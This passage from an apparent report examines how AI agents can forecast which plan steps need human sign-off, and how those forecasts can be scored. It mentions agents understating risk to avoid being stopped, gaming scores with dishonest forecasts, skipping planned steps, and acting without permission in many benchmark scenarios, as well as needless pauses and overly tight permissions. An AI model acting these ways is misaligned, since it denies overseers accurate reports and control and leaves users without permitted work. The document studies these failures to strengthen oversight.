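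Some of this fall is expected because a single missed step counts as a failure and longer plans have more steps to miss. If an agent follows each step with the same probability, independently of the others, a rate of 37% for plans of four or five steps implies about 24% for plans of six or seven. DeepSeek-V4's 21.4% is close to that. The other two models fell much further, so length also seems to have made them less likely to follow each step.

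The check is rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.35. Also, none of the three models is among the strongest available.

Agents also depart from plans that people write for them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of programming agents, most of them under some version of a standard plan to find the bug, reproduce it, patch the code and test the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations.

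The harness can go further and fix the order of steps by giving the agent one at a time, but the agent still may not finish. When a fixed plan was enforced this way, the three models completed every step on only 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks before reaching the action limit.

The chance that a reviewer will be needed depends partly on whether the agent departs from its plan. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a refund agent will send the emails in its plan, and a 75% chance that they will need sign-off if it does. The probability that a reviewer will have to approve emails is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

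It may be harder to predict when an agent will need sign-off than what it will need sign-off for. According to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, agents that repeat a task choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order. A forecast that a job will involve an email needing approval may therefore be more accurate than a forecast of when the email will be ready.

### Conditional forecasts

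An agent that doesn't know a fact may still know what would follow from it. Suppose company policy requires approval for any batch of refunds that totals more than $5,000. Before calculating the total, the agent can write "sign-off if the total exceeds $5,000" beside the refund step. This conditional forecast is more informative than a single probability because it identifies the fact that determines whether sign-off is needed.

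The law of total probability turns conditional forecasts into a single number. If A is the event that the total exceeds $5,000, and S is the event that the step needs sign-off, then

P(S) = P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the agent estimates a 90% chance that the total will exceed $5,000, which would make approval mandatory. If the total is lower, there is still a 50% chance that the step will need approval, because policy also requires it when a customer has recently changed bank accounts. The forecast probability of needing approval is then 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, the number in the original plan.

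The reviewer can do more with the conditional version. If she already knows the total is about $3,000, she can replace the agent's 90% with 0, and the forecast drops to 0.5. If she thinks the policy's limit is $10,000, she can see the mistake, which she couldn't have seen from 0.95 alone. The harness can also check the total as soon as step 2 produces it and update the forecast for step 4 before the agent gets there.

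A conditional forecast can be exactly right when no single probability would be. In the DeputyBench invoice task, "do not pay unless the recipient has passed verification" is correct in both versions, while the best forecast from the request alone is 50%.

However, conditions based on just three yes-or-no facts produce eight cases, so an agent has to choose the few facts that matter most. Zhou's results suggest that current agents are not good at this. The agents' questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, but also 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that would not. And no condition on the refund total would have revealed the tax entry.

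### Why revisions should average zero

An agent can revise its forecasts as it learns more. In the refund example, the forecast probability that step 4 will need sign-off is 0.95 until the agent calculates the total. It then rises to 1 if the total exceeds $5,000, which has a probability of 0.9, or falls to 0.5 if it doesn't. The expected change is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.

If the agent expected reading the total to raise its forecast on average, it would already have reason to give a higher forecast. In general, if the forecast at plan time, p₀, and a later forecast for the same step, p₁, each make full use of what the agent knows at the time, then the expected value of p₁, given everything the agent knows at plan time, is p₀.

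A weaker version needs only calibration. If 20% of a large set of steps turn out to need sign-off, calibrated forecasts average 0.20 both at plan time and just before execution, so the revisions between them average zero. Individual forecasts can still change a lot, and most can change in the same direction. For example, of twenty steps given 0.05, nineteen might fall to 0 while one rises to 1. Counting only the direction of the changes would suggest a downward trend, even though the average stayed at 0.05.

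If an agent's average forecast drifts steadily between planning and execution over many plans, that is a sign that something is wrong. Suppose that forecasts for 1,000 steps average 0.20 at plan time and 0.35 just before execution. If about 350 of the steps need sign-off, the early forecasts were too low. The agent may have ignored evidence it already had, assumed that everything would go to plan, or understated the risk to avoid being stopped. If only 200 need sign-off, the early forecasts were right on average and the agent became too cautious as it worked. Similarly, if an agent's confidence in its own success falls on average during execution and the later figures are accurate, its initial confidence was too high.

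Measuring drift requires only the forecasts, but telling which set of forecasts was wrong also requires knowing which steps really needed sign-off. Drift has to be measured on the same steps throughout, because if an agent drops its riskiest steps halfway through, the average forecast will fall even if no individual forecast has changed. Early approval has a similar effect, because by rule a step that the reviewer has already approved no longer needs sign-off.

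Passing this test doesn't make forecasts useful. An agent that gives every step 0.20 and never changes its mind has no drift at all.

### Why not wait for the run-time gate?

When an action reaches a run-time gate, the harness has the exact amount, the recipient and everything the agent has read so far. No one has to predict whether the agent will follow its plan, because the action is about to run. A check that uses all this information well should be more accurate than any forecast made at plan time. One could argue that plan-time forecasts are therefore pointless and that companies should work on better gates instead. JarvisBench gives this argument some support, since asking in the middle of the job worked well there.

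However, people have to make some decisions before better information is available. A gate at step 4 can control whether the refunds go out, but it comes too late for deciding whether to start the job on a Friday evening or get a lawyer's view of the contracts first. A manager has to make those decisions with what is known at plan time, and a calibrated forecast of 0.60 is more useful than no forecast.

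The DeputyBench results also show that a sign-off gate can come too late even for the harm it is supposed to prevent. A gate on payments would not have stopped an agent from opening confidential bank details before declining to pay. The company should also put a gate on those records, but someone has to realise in advance that the records need one.

The objection does hold against replacing gates with forecasts. A payment that was forecast as unlikely to need sign-off still needs a check, because the agent may have lacked a lot of information when it made the forecast. A check is also needed when a high forecast has led to early approval, since the amount or recipient could change after the approval is given.

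Forecasting is of little use for short jobs. If an agent works for 45 seconds while its user watches, she will see almost at once which steps stop at the approval gate. That is more reliable than a forecast, and she has little to arrange in the meantime.

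## How to score forecasts against what happened

For longer jobs, a company can test the forecasts by comparing them with what happened over many plans. It freezes each plan's forecasts, matches the planned steps to the steps that ran, labels the steps that needed sign-off, and computes the scores. The scores are easy to compute, but the choices made in matching and labelling can change whether the forecasts look good or bad.

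### Freezing the forecasts and matching the steps

Freezing the forecasts means storing them with the plan, before any step that changes something has run, where neither the agent nor the reviewer can edit them. The record should also specify the sense of "need", the version of the company's policy and the threshold for flagging, since anyone who chooses these afterwards can pick the ones that make the forecasts look best. If the agent replans halfway through, its new forecasts should go in a separate record. The agent made them with more information, so mixing them with the originals would make plan-time forecasts look more accurate than they are.

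Process mining, which compares business processes as designed with logs of what people did, has a standard method for matching steps. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes how a program builds an "alignment" by pairing logged activities with designed ones where it can. The program marks unmatched logged activities as inserted and unmatched designed activities as missing. Each insertion or omission adds a penalty, and the program looks for the pairing with the lowest total. For the refund job, the alignment would have six pairs and one inserted step, the tax entry.

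Researchers use similar methods for AI agents. The checker in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* matches individual steps, while Liu and colleagues match coarser units, the phases of a bug fix. They compute the share of planned phases that occurred and the share that first occurred in the right order. They also compute the share of all phases, planned or observed, that belong to the plan. If the plan has four phases and an agent only reads the code and patches it, the agent has completed two of them, so the first share is 0.5. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three shares.

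Coarse units are much easier to match. Liu and colleagues' program and two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which phase an action belonged to (0.99, where 1 is perfect). The two judges of the ALFWorld runs mentioned earlier agreed on only 71% of the runs. A plan is therefore easier to score if each step names a type of action and a target, such as a payment to a customer.

Scoring sign-off forecasts by the exact order of steps is usually wrong, because a refund needs the same sign-off whether it goes out before or after the agent corrects the customer records. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that rigid comparison with a reference sequence penalises valid runs, and it uses language models as judges instead. On one set of research tasks, the judges agreed with human annotators 73% of the time on average. That figure covers several qualities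 besides whether the agent followed its plan, but it suggests that people should check a sample of any automatic matches.

Even with good matching, one planned step can turn into many actions. If the agent splits "issue refunds" into forty payments, the forecast of 0.95 still concerns one event, so the scorer counts it once, as a yes if any payment needed sign-off. The probability for a single payment could be much lower. If each payment had a 5% chance of needing sign-off, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would need it would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87.

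If the agent merges two steps, say by sending the emails and posting the internal summary in one action, the two forecasts may share one outcome. If the reviewer can tell which part needed sign-off, each forecast gets its own label. Otherwise the scorer has to combine the forecasts into a probability that at least one part needs sign-off. That probability is between 0.60, the larger forecast, and 0.65, the sum of the two. It is 0.62 if the two are independent.

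A dropped step counts as a no if the forecast was the probability that the step would run and need sign-off. If the forecast was the probability that the step would need sign-off given that it ran, the scorer leaves the step out. For the emails in the earlier example, the first kind of forecast was 0.60 and the second was 0.75. The record has to show which kind the agent gave. These rules don't apply to a step that the agent dropped because a reviewer refused consent, since that step did need sign-off.

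A step the agent adds, like the tax entry, has an outcome but no forecast, and there is no neutral way to score it.

### The measures

Let p be the forecast for a step, and let y be 1 if the step needed sign-off and 0 if it didn't. Precision and recall use only the flags:

Precision = flagged steps that needed sign-off / all flagged steps

Recall = flagged steps that needed sign-off / all steps that needed sign-off

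Ask-F1 combines the same two quantities for an agent's questions. Neither of them distinguishes a forecast of 0.51 from one of 0.99 if the threshold is 0.5. The Brier score and the log score use the probabilities themselves. Each is an average over steps, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log score = average of −ln(p) for steps that needed sign-off and −ln(1 − p) for steps that didn't

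The Brier penalty for one step is at most 1, while the log penalty has no limit. A forecast of 0 for a step that needed sign-off makes the whole log score infinite.

The cost-weighted loss puts a price on each kind of mistake. If a missed step costs c₁ and a needless pause costs c₂, then

Loss = c₁ × missed steps + c₂ × needless pauses

To check calibration, the scorer groups steps with similar forecasts and compares the average forecast in each group with the share that needed sign-off. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Small groups can show large gaps by chance. If 50 steps have a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.30, anywhere from about 9 to 21 of them could easily need sign-off.

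Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 steps need sign-off. One forecaster gives every step 0.20. Another gives 0.60 to 20 steps, of which 12 need sign-off, and 0.10 to the other 80, of which 8 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second has 0.12. If b is the share of all steps that need sign-off, the Brier score equals the squared calibration error plus b(1 − b), minus a term for how far the sign-off rate in each group of steps with the same forecast differs from b. The second forecaster's score is 0.04 lower because it separates steps that are more likely to need sign-off from the rest.

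### Why a proper score favours honest forecasts

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier became the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

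The absolute difference between p and y, an obvious alternative to the Brier score, is not proper because agents would do best by rounding every forecast to 0 or 1. Suppose an agent believes that a step has a 30% chance of needing sign-off. Forecasting 0.30 gives it an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while forecasting 0 gives it an expected penalty of only 0.30.

Squaring the distance removes this incentive. Let q be the probability the agent believes and p the one it states. With probability q the step needs sign-off and the penalty is (1 − p)². Otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

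q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain it is about the step. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting honestly. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses the same term to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. The log score is strictly proper too.

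The cost-weighted loss is proper only if the threshold matches the costs. If a missed step costs $90 and a needless pause costs $10, the right threshold is 10/(10 + 90) = 0.10. Even then the loss is not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, because it scores all forecasts on the same side of the threshold the same. For example, an agent whose actual estimate is 0.30 has the same expected loss if it reports 0.80.

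Two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen even with unlimited data. The choice of score therefore has to reflect which errors matter in the application.

### Scoring the refund plan

The table scores the six planned steps of the refund example using the original labels, which count a step if it needed sign-off in any of the four senses.

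| Step | Forecast | Needed sign-off? | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read billing records | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 2. Work out who was overcharged | 0.10 | Yes | 0.8100 | 2.30 |
| 3. Correct customer records | 0.30 | No | 0.0900 | 0.36 |
| 4. Issue refunds | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 5. Email customers | 0.60 | Yes | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| 6. Post an internal summary | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
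| Average | | | 0.178 | 0.554 |

A forecaster who gave every step 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693, so the agent did better on both. Most of its penalty comes from step 2. If it had given that step 0.001 instead of 0.10, its Brier score would have risen to 0.209, still better than the constant forecast, but its log score would have risen to 1.32, much worse than the constant forecast.

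The tax entry needed sign-off too, and the agent gave it no forecast. One could argue that leaving a step out of the plan amounts to giving it a forecast of 0. That adds a penalty of 1 to the Brier total:

| Measure | Six planned steps | With the tax entry as a forecast of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's Brier score | 0.178 | 0.295 |
| Brier score of the best constant forecast | 0.250 (constant of 1/2) | 0.245 (constant of 4/7) |
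| Precision at a threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The agent scores better than the constant forecaster on the planned steps but worse once the tax entry is included. The comparison in the last column is unfair to the agent, though, because the constant forecaster gives 4/7 to the tax entry, which it hadn't foreseen either. If it instead gives 0 to the tax entry and 1/2 to the other steps, it scores 0.357, which is worse than the agent's score.

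A better solution is to add the line suggested earlier, which gives the probability that some unlisted step will need sign-off. In every plan, this either happens or doesn't, so the line can be scored like any other. If the agent had put 0.15 on that line, its Brier score would have been 0.256. Plans without the line need both a score for the listed steps and a count of the unlisted steps that needed sign-off.

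The definition of "need" affects the score even more than the tax entry does. The agent's six forecasts score 0.078 if we count only steps that needed sign-off by rule, and 0.361 if we count only steps that needed it by dependence.

### Steps that nobody reviewed

The refund example assumes that someone knows whether each step needed sign-off. This is realistic if need is defined by rule, because anyone can apply the policy to the log afterwards. Under the other definitions, the company usually learns whether a step needed sign-off only if somebody reviews it, and people mostly review flagged steps, so an unflagged mistake may never be discovered.

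Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination. They call it partial verification bias, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it makes a test look better at finding disease than it is. Checking more flagged cases doesn't correct this bias. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job postings as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, so checking only those postings would have turned up few errors and none of the remote jobs the model had missed.

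Auditing a sample of unflagged steps lets a company estimate how many steps needing sign-off the forecast missed. Suppose a company's agents plan and carry out 1,000 steps and flag 100, of which 40 turn out to need sign-off. Precision is 40%. Without an audit, the company knows only about those 40 flagged steps, so recall appears to be 100%. The company then picks 90 of the 900 unflagged steps at random, reviews them and finds that 3 needed sign-off.

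Each audited step represents ten unflagged ones, so the estimated number of misses is 3 × 10 = 30. Estimated recall is 40/(40 + 30) = 57%. If the company counted only the three misses without weighting them, it would get 40/43 = 93%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a similar case in cancer screening. The scan appears to detect 91% of cancers, but the estimate falls to 57% after correction for the patients who never had a biopsy. The corrected estimate depends on five missed cancers among 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. If the biopsies had found two missed cancers, it would have been 77%, and with one, 87%.

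The company's estimate is just as uncertain. Finding 3 misses in a sample of 90 steps is compatible, at 95% confidence, with roughly 6 to 85 misses among all 900, so recall could be from 32% to 87%. That is enough to rule out the apparent 100%, but not to tell whether the forecasts catch most of the steps that need sign-off. If the company audited 360 steps and found 12 misses, the range would narrow to about 44% to 72%.

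Very small audits also tend to overstate the forecaster's recall. If there really are 30 misses among the 900 steps, an audit of ten finds none of them about 71% of the time and puts recall at 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have an incentive to check less. An audit result should be reported with the range of recall values consistent with it, so that readers can see how little a small audit shows.

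AUROC estimates can also be unreliable when many outcomes are missing. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients and a test with a true AUROC of 0.750, but made the definitive result available for only about 10% of the patients, mostly those with high test values. Across five repetitions on the same patients, the AUROC corrected for the missing results ranged from 0.550 to 0.852.

A company can learn more from the same number of audits by concentrating on doubtful steps. Suppose 100 of the unflagged steps have forecasts just below the threshold and 800 have very low forecasts. The company audits 50 of the 100, so each counts for 2, and 40 of the 800, so each counts for 20. If it finds five misses among the doubtful steps and one among the others, it estimates 5 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 30 misses. Weighting all 90 audited steps equally would give an estimate of 60.

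*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this method to check language models' answers, grouped by stated confidence. The estimate is valid even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, because it relies only on random sampling within each group. But in the example, a single audited step accounts for two-thirds of the estimated misses. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) describes this weakness of unequal sampling and divides by the sum of the sampled weights, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased.

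The same weights apply to the Brier score and the other averages. A flagged step that someone reviewed counts once, and an audited unflagged step counts for all the steps it represents.

Auditors also have to apply the same standard to every step. If they read flagged steps carefully but only glance at the others, they will miss some steps that needed sign-off, and recall will look too high. They should see only what was known just before the step ran, because after a refund has gone wrong, almost anyone would say they had wanted to check it.

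### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose the agent had given step 2 a forecast of 0.60. The flag might have prompted it to search the company's files again and find an amendment that settled which contract governed. Nobody would then have had to approve anything, and the forecast would have looked too high. A flag on a harmless email might instead make the reviewer suspicious enough to find a reason to object, and the forecast would look right.

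According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that published economic forecasts would always undermine themselves. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

If the probability of the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a Covid-19 example that also applies to agents. Suppose an agent searches the files again whenever it forecasts a probability above 0.5 that a step will need sign-off, and the step needs sign-off exactly when the agent doesn't search. Then a forecast above 0.5 makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

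A conditional forecast solves this problem. For example, "Needs sign-off unless the agent searches again" is correct whether or not it does. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only by changing whether the condition is met. If the flag also makes the reviewer suspicious, the forecast has to be conditional on that suspicion too.

Forecasts that affect what they predict also undermine the argument for the Brier score, which assumes that the agent cannot influence q. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple model in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose it moves halfway, and that a step would have a 20% chance of needing sign-off if nobody saw a forecast. An honest forecast of 0.20 leaves the probability unchanged and has an expected penalty of 0.16. A forecast of 0 lowers the probability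 to 0.10 and has an expected penalty of 0.10. Giving the dishonest forecast a lower penalty is a serious flaw if developers use the scores as training rewards. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can fail even for well-chosen conditional forecasts, though they construct scores that work under further assumptions.

Hiding some of the forecasts makes evaluation simpler. The harness stores forecasts for every plan, then randomizes whether the agent sees them while it works and, separately, whether the reviewer sees them. Plans where neither sees them show how accurate the forecasts are when they have no influence. The other combinations show how much seeing the forecasts changes the agent's work and the reviewer's decisions. Run-time gates stay on throughout. To hide forecasts that the agent wrote itself, the harness has to remove them from the agent's context before execution.

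Flagging a step may have little effect on what the agent does unless the harness enforces the flag. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), language models that stated low confidence in an answer often gave it despite a penalty for errors, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models for their confidence did not change their accuracy. Both studies tested models on questions rather than long tasks with tools.

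People respond to forecasts, but not always usefully. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a computer-generated risk assessment for a random selection of bail hearings. The assessment recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the assessment and 69.9% without it, but they were no more accurate with it than without it.

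The trial also had missing labels. If the judge demanded cash bail, nobody learned how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still lets researchers estimate the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the recommendation, without knowing either rate. Their method assumes that the recommendation affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. A sign-off trial would have to meet a similar condition. If the agent also saw the flags and worked differently as a result, the trial could not isolate the reviewer's response.

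If flags are shown on a random half of each reviewer's plans, a reviewer may learn that payments are often flagged and become stricter about all payments. The unflagged plans are then no longer a fair comparison, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that such habits can make the measured effect too small. Randomizing by reviewer or team avoids this but needs more people. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines whether trials measure how the effect changes as people see more of an algorithm's output, which matters because reviewers may stop reading flags after a month.

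Another design separates the effect of the information in a flag from the effect of being flagged at all. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026), placement officers saw recommendations from either an algorithm or an imitation of the usual procedure, in the same format and without knowing which. Reviewers could likewise see flags from the agent's forecasts on some plans and from a simple rule on others, so that any suspicion flags arouse would affect both groups of plans.

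### Labels from a known solution

When a test task has a known solution, a program can label every possible action without asking anyone. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) does this for AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The known solution is to read the notice, list the scheduled payments and change the rent to 1,200.

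Ajar tests defences, meaning any run-time gates that allow or deny actions. It presents a defence with actions the task needs and others it doesn't, such as checking the account balance, changing the rent to a wrong amount, and redirecting another payment to an attacker's account. The 97 tasks produced 10,471 tests. Because Ajar doesn't run an agent, it can test actions that no agent happened to attempt.

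Sharma and colleagues score a defence by its leakage, the share of unneeded actions it allows, weighted by potential harm. They also report its sufficiency, the share of required actions it allows. A defence that denies everything has no leakage but lets no task finish. Claude Code's automatic mode had a leakage of 0.30, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for the four other defences in their standard configurations.

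These scores measure run-time decisions, and the labels don't show whether a step needs sign-off. Ajar labels changing the rent "allow" because the task requires it, but a company might still require a signature. It labels checking the balance "deny" because the task doesn't require it, although no one would want to be asked about it. To test forecasts, one could keep the known solutions, add a written policy on which actions need consent, and have a program apply that policy to label each step.

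Automatic labels also contain errors. AgentDojo's built-in checks confirmed only 27% of Ajar's labels, and the rest depend on Sharma and colleagues' rules. An agent that reaches the goal with a tool outside the known solution gets a "deny" label for a good action.

### Rare severe steps and dependent steps

A score averaged over all steps can hide a disastrous mistake. If one step in 1,000 would wipe a customer database and the agent gives it a 0.01 probability of needing sign-off, the mistake adds only about 0.001 to the Brier score. An audit of one in ten unflagged steps would probably miss it too.

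When few steps need sign-off, an audit that finds a low rate of missed items may still reveal little about recall. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of items are relevant and an audit establishes that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the total, so half the relevant items could be missing. For severe steps, it is better to add test plans known to contain them, much as Ajar includes the attacker's actions in every task where AgentDojo has them.

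Weighting steps by severity helps. Ajar's weights rise from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The choice of weights somewhat affects how defences rank. When Sharma and colleagues counted all unneeded actions equally, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the original, where 1 would mean the same order.

For forecasts, the weights have to depend on the type of step, not on the outcome. Suppose the scorer multiplies the Brier penalty by 27 only when a step turns out to need sign-off. An agent that believes a step has a 0.10 probability of needing sign-off would then get its best expected score by forecasting 0.75. If the scorer instead multiplies the penalty by 27 for every payment, whether or not it needed sign-off, the agent gets its best expected score by forecasting 0.10.

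Steps in one plan are also less informative than the same number of steps from separate plans. If the agent misreads a contract, its forecasts for the calculation, the refunds and the emails may all be wrong for the same reason. With 100 plans of ten steps each and a correlation of 0.2 between the errors within a plan, the 1,000 steps provide about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 357 independent steps.

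Sharma and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole tasks when they compute confidence intervals. In their data, using more than about a quarter of each task's tests barely changed the estimates. Running the same defence on the same questions again did change the estimates, because the language models behind the defences answered 2% to 9% of the questions differently. Forecasts from a language model may vary in the same way, so evaluators should collect each forecast more than once.

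### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the audit example, about 70 of the 1,000 steps needed sign-off, so an agent that never flags anything is right about 93% of the time, and a constant forecast of 0.07 has a Brier score of 0.065. That is far lower than the refund agent's 0.178 only because most steps in the larger set are easy, so Brier scores should be compared only between forecasts of the same steps.

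The simplest baseline gives every step the same probability of needing sign-off, equal to the share of steps that needed it in earlier plans. The constants 1/2 and 4/7 in the refund example are stricter baselines because they use the plan's own outcomes, which nobody knew beforehand. Another baseline uses only a step's position in the plan.

The rule "flag every payment" is harder to beat. In the refund plan it flags only step 4, so its precision is 1, but its recall on the planned steps is 1/3, lower than the agent's 2/3 at a threshold of 0.5. To compare Brier scores, the company needs to use past records to turn the rule into probabilities. If 90% of payments and 20% of other steps had needed sign-off, the rule would score 0.235, again worse than the agent.

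The comparison changes if a rule decides which steps need sign-off. Under a policy that requires approval only for payments and tax entries, "flag every payment" makes no mistakes on the six planned steps, while the agent needlessly flags the emails. A company with such a policy should compare the agent with a program that looks up each planned action in the policy. The agent can do better than that program only where the lookup fails, for example when approval depends on an amount nobody has calculated yet.

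## How well agents predict which actions need permission

The closest existing test of plan-time prediction covers file permissions. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) give a model a task and a terminal environment. Before anything runs, the model has to write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. The policy should follow "least privilege", meaning it grants enough authority to finish the task and no more.

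AuthBench has 120 realistic terminal tasks. People reviewed the permission labels, and programs check whether the task succeeds under the policy and whether an attack succeeds. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) has a separate benchmark, also called AuthBench, which tests whether an enforcement system blocks tool calls that go beyond the task.

In AuthBench, frontier models often left out permissions the task required while granting others that were unused or sensitive. Suppose the refund agent has to run a payment script that reads a table of exchange rates. A model might leave out permission to read the table, causing the script to fail, and still grant access to the payroll folder, which the job doesn't need.

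A company can't correct a model that errs in both directions by moving a threshold, because loosening the model's policy exposes more files and tightening it breaks more tasks. That fix would work only if the model were consistently too cautious or too permissive. The problem looks like poor discrimination between actions that need permission and actions that don't, though AuthBench can't measure this directly because it collects no probabilities.

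Longer reasoning didn't help. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently, either granting broad access that exposed sensitive files or writing tight policies that broke the task. Yan and colleagues think writing a policy in one go is hard because the model has to find every necessary permission while rejecting every unnecessary one.

In their two-stage alternative, the model first simulates the task from start to finish and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether anything in the task justifies each entry and whether the entry is sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models whose policies had been too tight, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested. An agent could forecast sign-off similarly, by walking through the job to look for missing steps before giving any probabilities. A walk-through might have revealed the tax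 entry in the refund example, but AuthBench doesn't test that.

Like a sign-off forecast, AuthBench covers a whole task in advance, but it covers permissions rather than sign-offs. The refund agent needs permission both to read the billing records, which nobody has to approve each time, and to run the payment script, which may need sign-off. A perfect policy would include both permissions without distinguishing them, and the reviewer couldn't use it to work out when to be available.

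*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) examines permissions at a level closer to individual steps. A main agent divides a job among subagents and sets each one's permissions before it starts. In a job about a land boundary, the base model gave the whole image folder to the subagent analysing satellite images. A version trained to grant less access gave that subagent two images and one metadata file. The trained version completed all five rounds of the task and the base model completed four, so the narrower access did no apparent harm in this one case.

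Like Ajar's labels, permission labels can wrongly penalize a model that finds a different solution. Suppose an agent can get a customer's address from either the mailbox or the contact list. If the label lists the contacts and the model chooses the mailbox, the model appears to have missed a necessary permission and added an unnecessary one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one minimal set of permissions for 29.8–33.3% of tasks using Microsoft's published permission tables for its Graph service, but for only 3.2% of tasks using Google's. AuthBench's programs reduce this problem by checking whether the task succeeds. Sign-off labels will have the same problem if two routes to a result need approval at different steps.

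### Judging one proposed action

DelegationBench tests a decision closer to sign-off, but only for one action at a time. Pochampally showed ten models an instruction, some context and a proposed tool call, and each model chose whether to act, ask permission, request a fact or refuse. The reference labels are majority votes by the three students described earlier. The label is to act in 69 scenarios, ask permission in 71, request a fact in 8 and refuse in 1, so the results mainly measure how well models choose between acting and asking permission.

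| Model | Acted when the majority would not | Held back when the majority would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
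| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differ much more in how often they act without permission than in how often they hold back needlessly. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, matched the students' exact majority answer in 73.4% of scenarios. Each student agreed with the other two in 73.8% to 79.8% of scenarios, so the model was nearly as close to the students as they were to each other.

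Even the best of these error rates would cause many needless pauses in ordinary work. In the earlier audit example, about 70 of 1,000 steps needed sign-off. At Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's error rates, an agent would flag about 56 of those 70, but also about 270 of the other 930, so only 17% of its flags would be right. Real plans should be easier, because DelegationBench concentrates on doubtful cases and many steps in a real plan are harmless, such as reading a file.

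Agreement with people can also be misleading. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that checks for risky words and for phrases that suggest missing information. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But DelegationBench has 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in a single respect, such as whether the user can undo the action. The rule changed its answer in only 9 of these pairs (19%), while the models moved in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them. A test of sign-off forecasts could include similar pairs of plans, to check that the forecasts respond to relevant differences between plans and not just to words like "delete".

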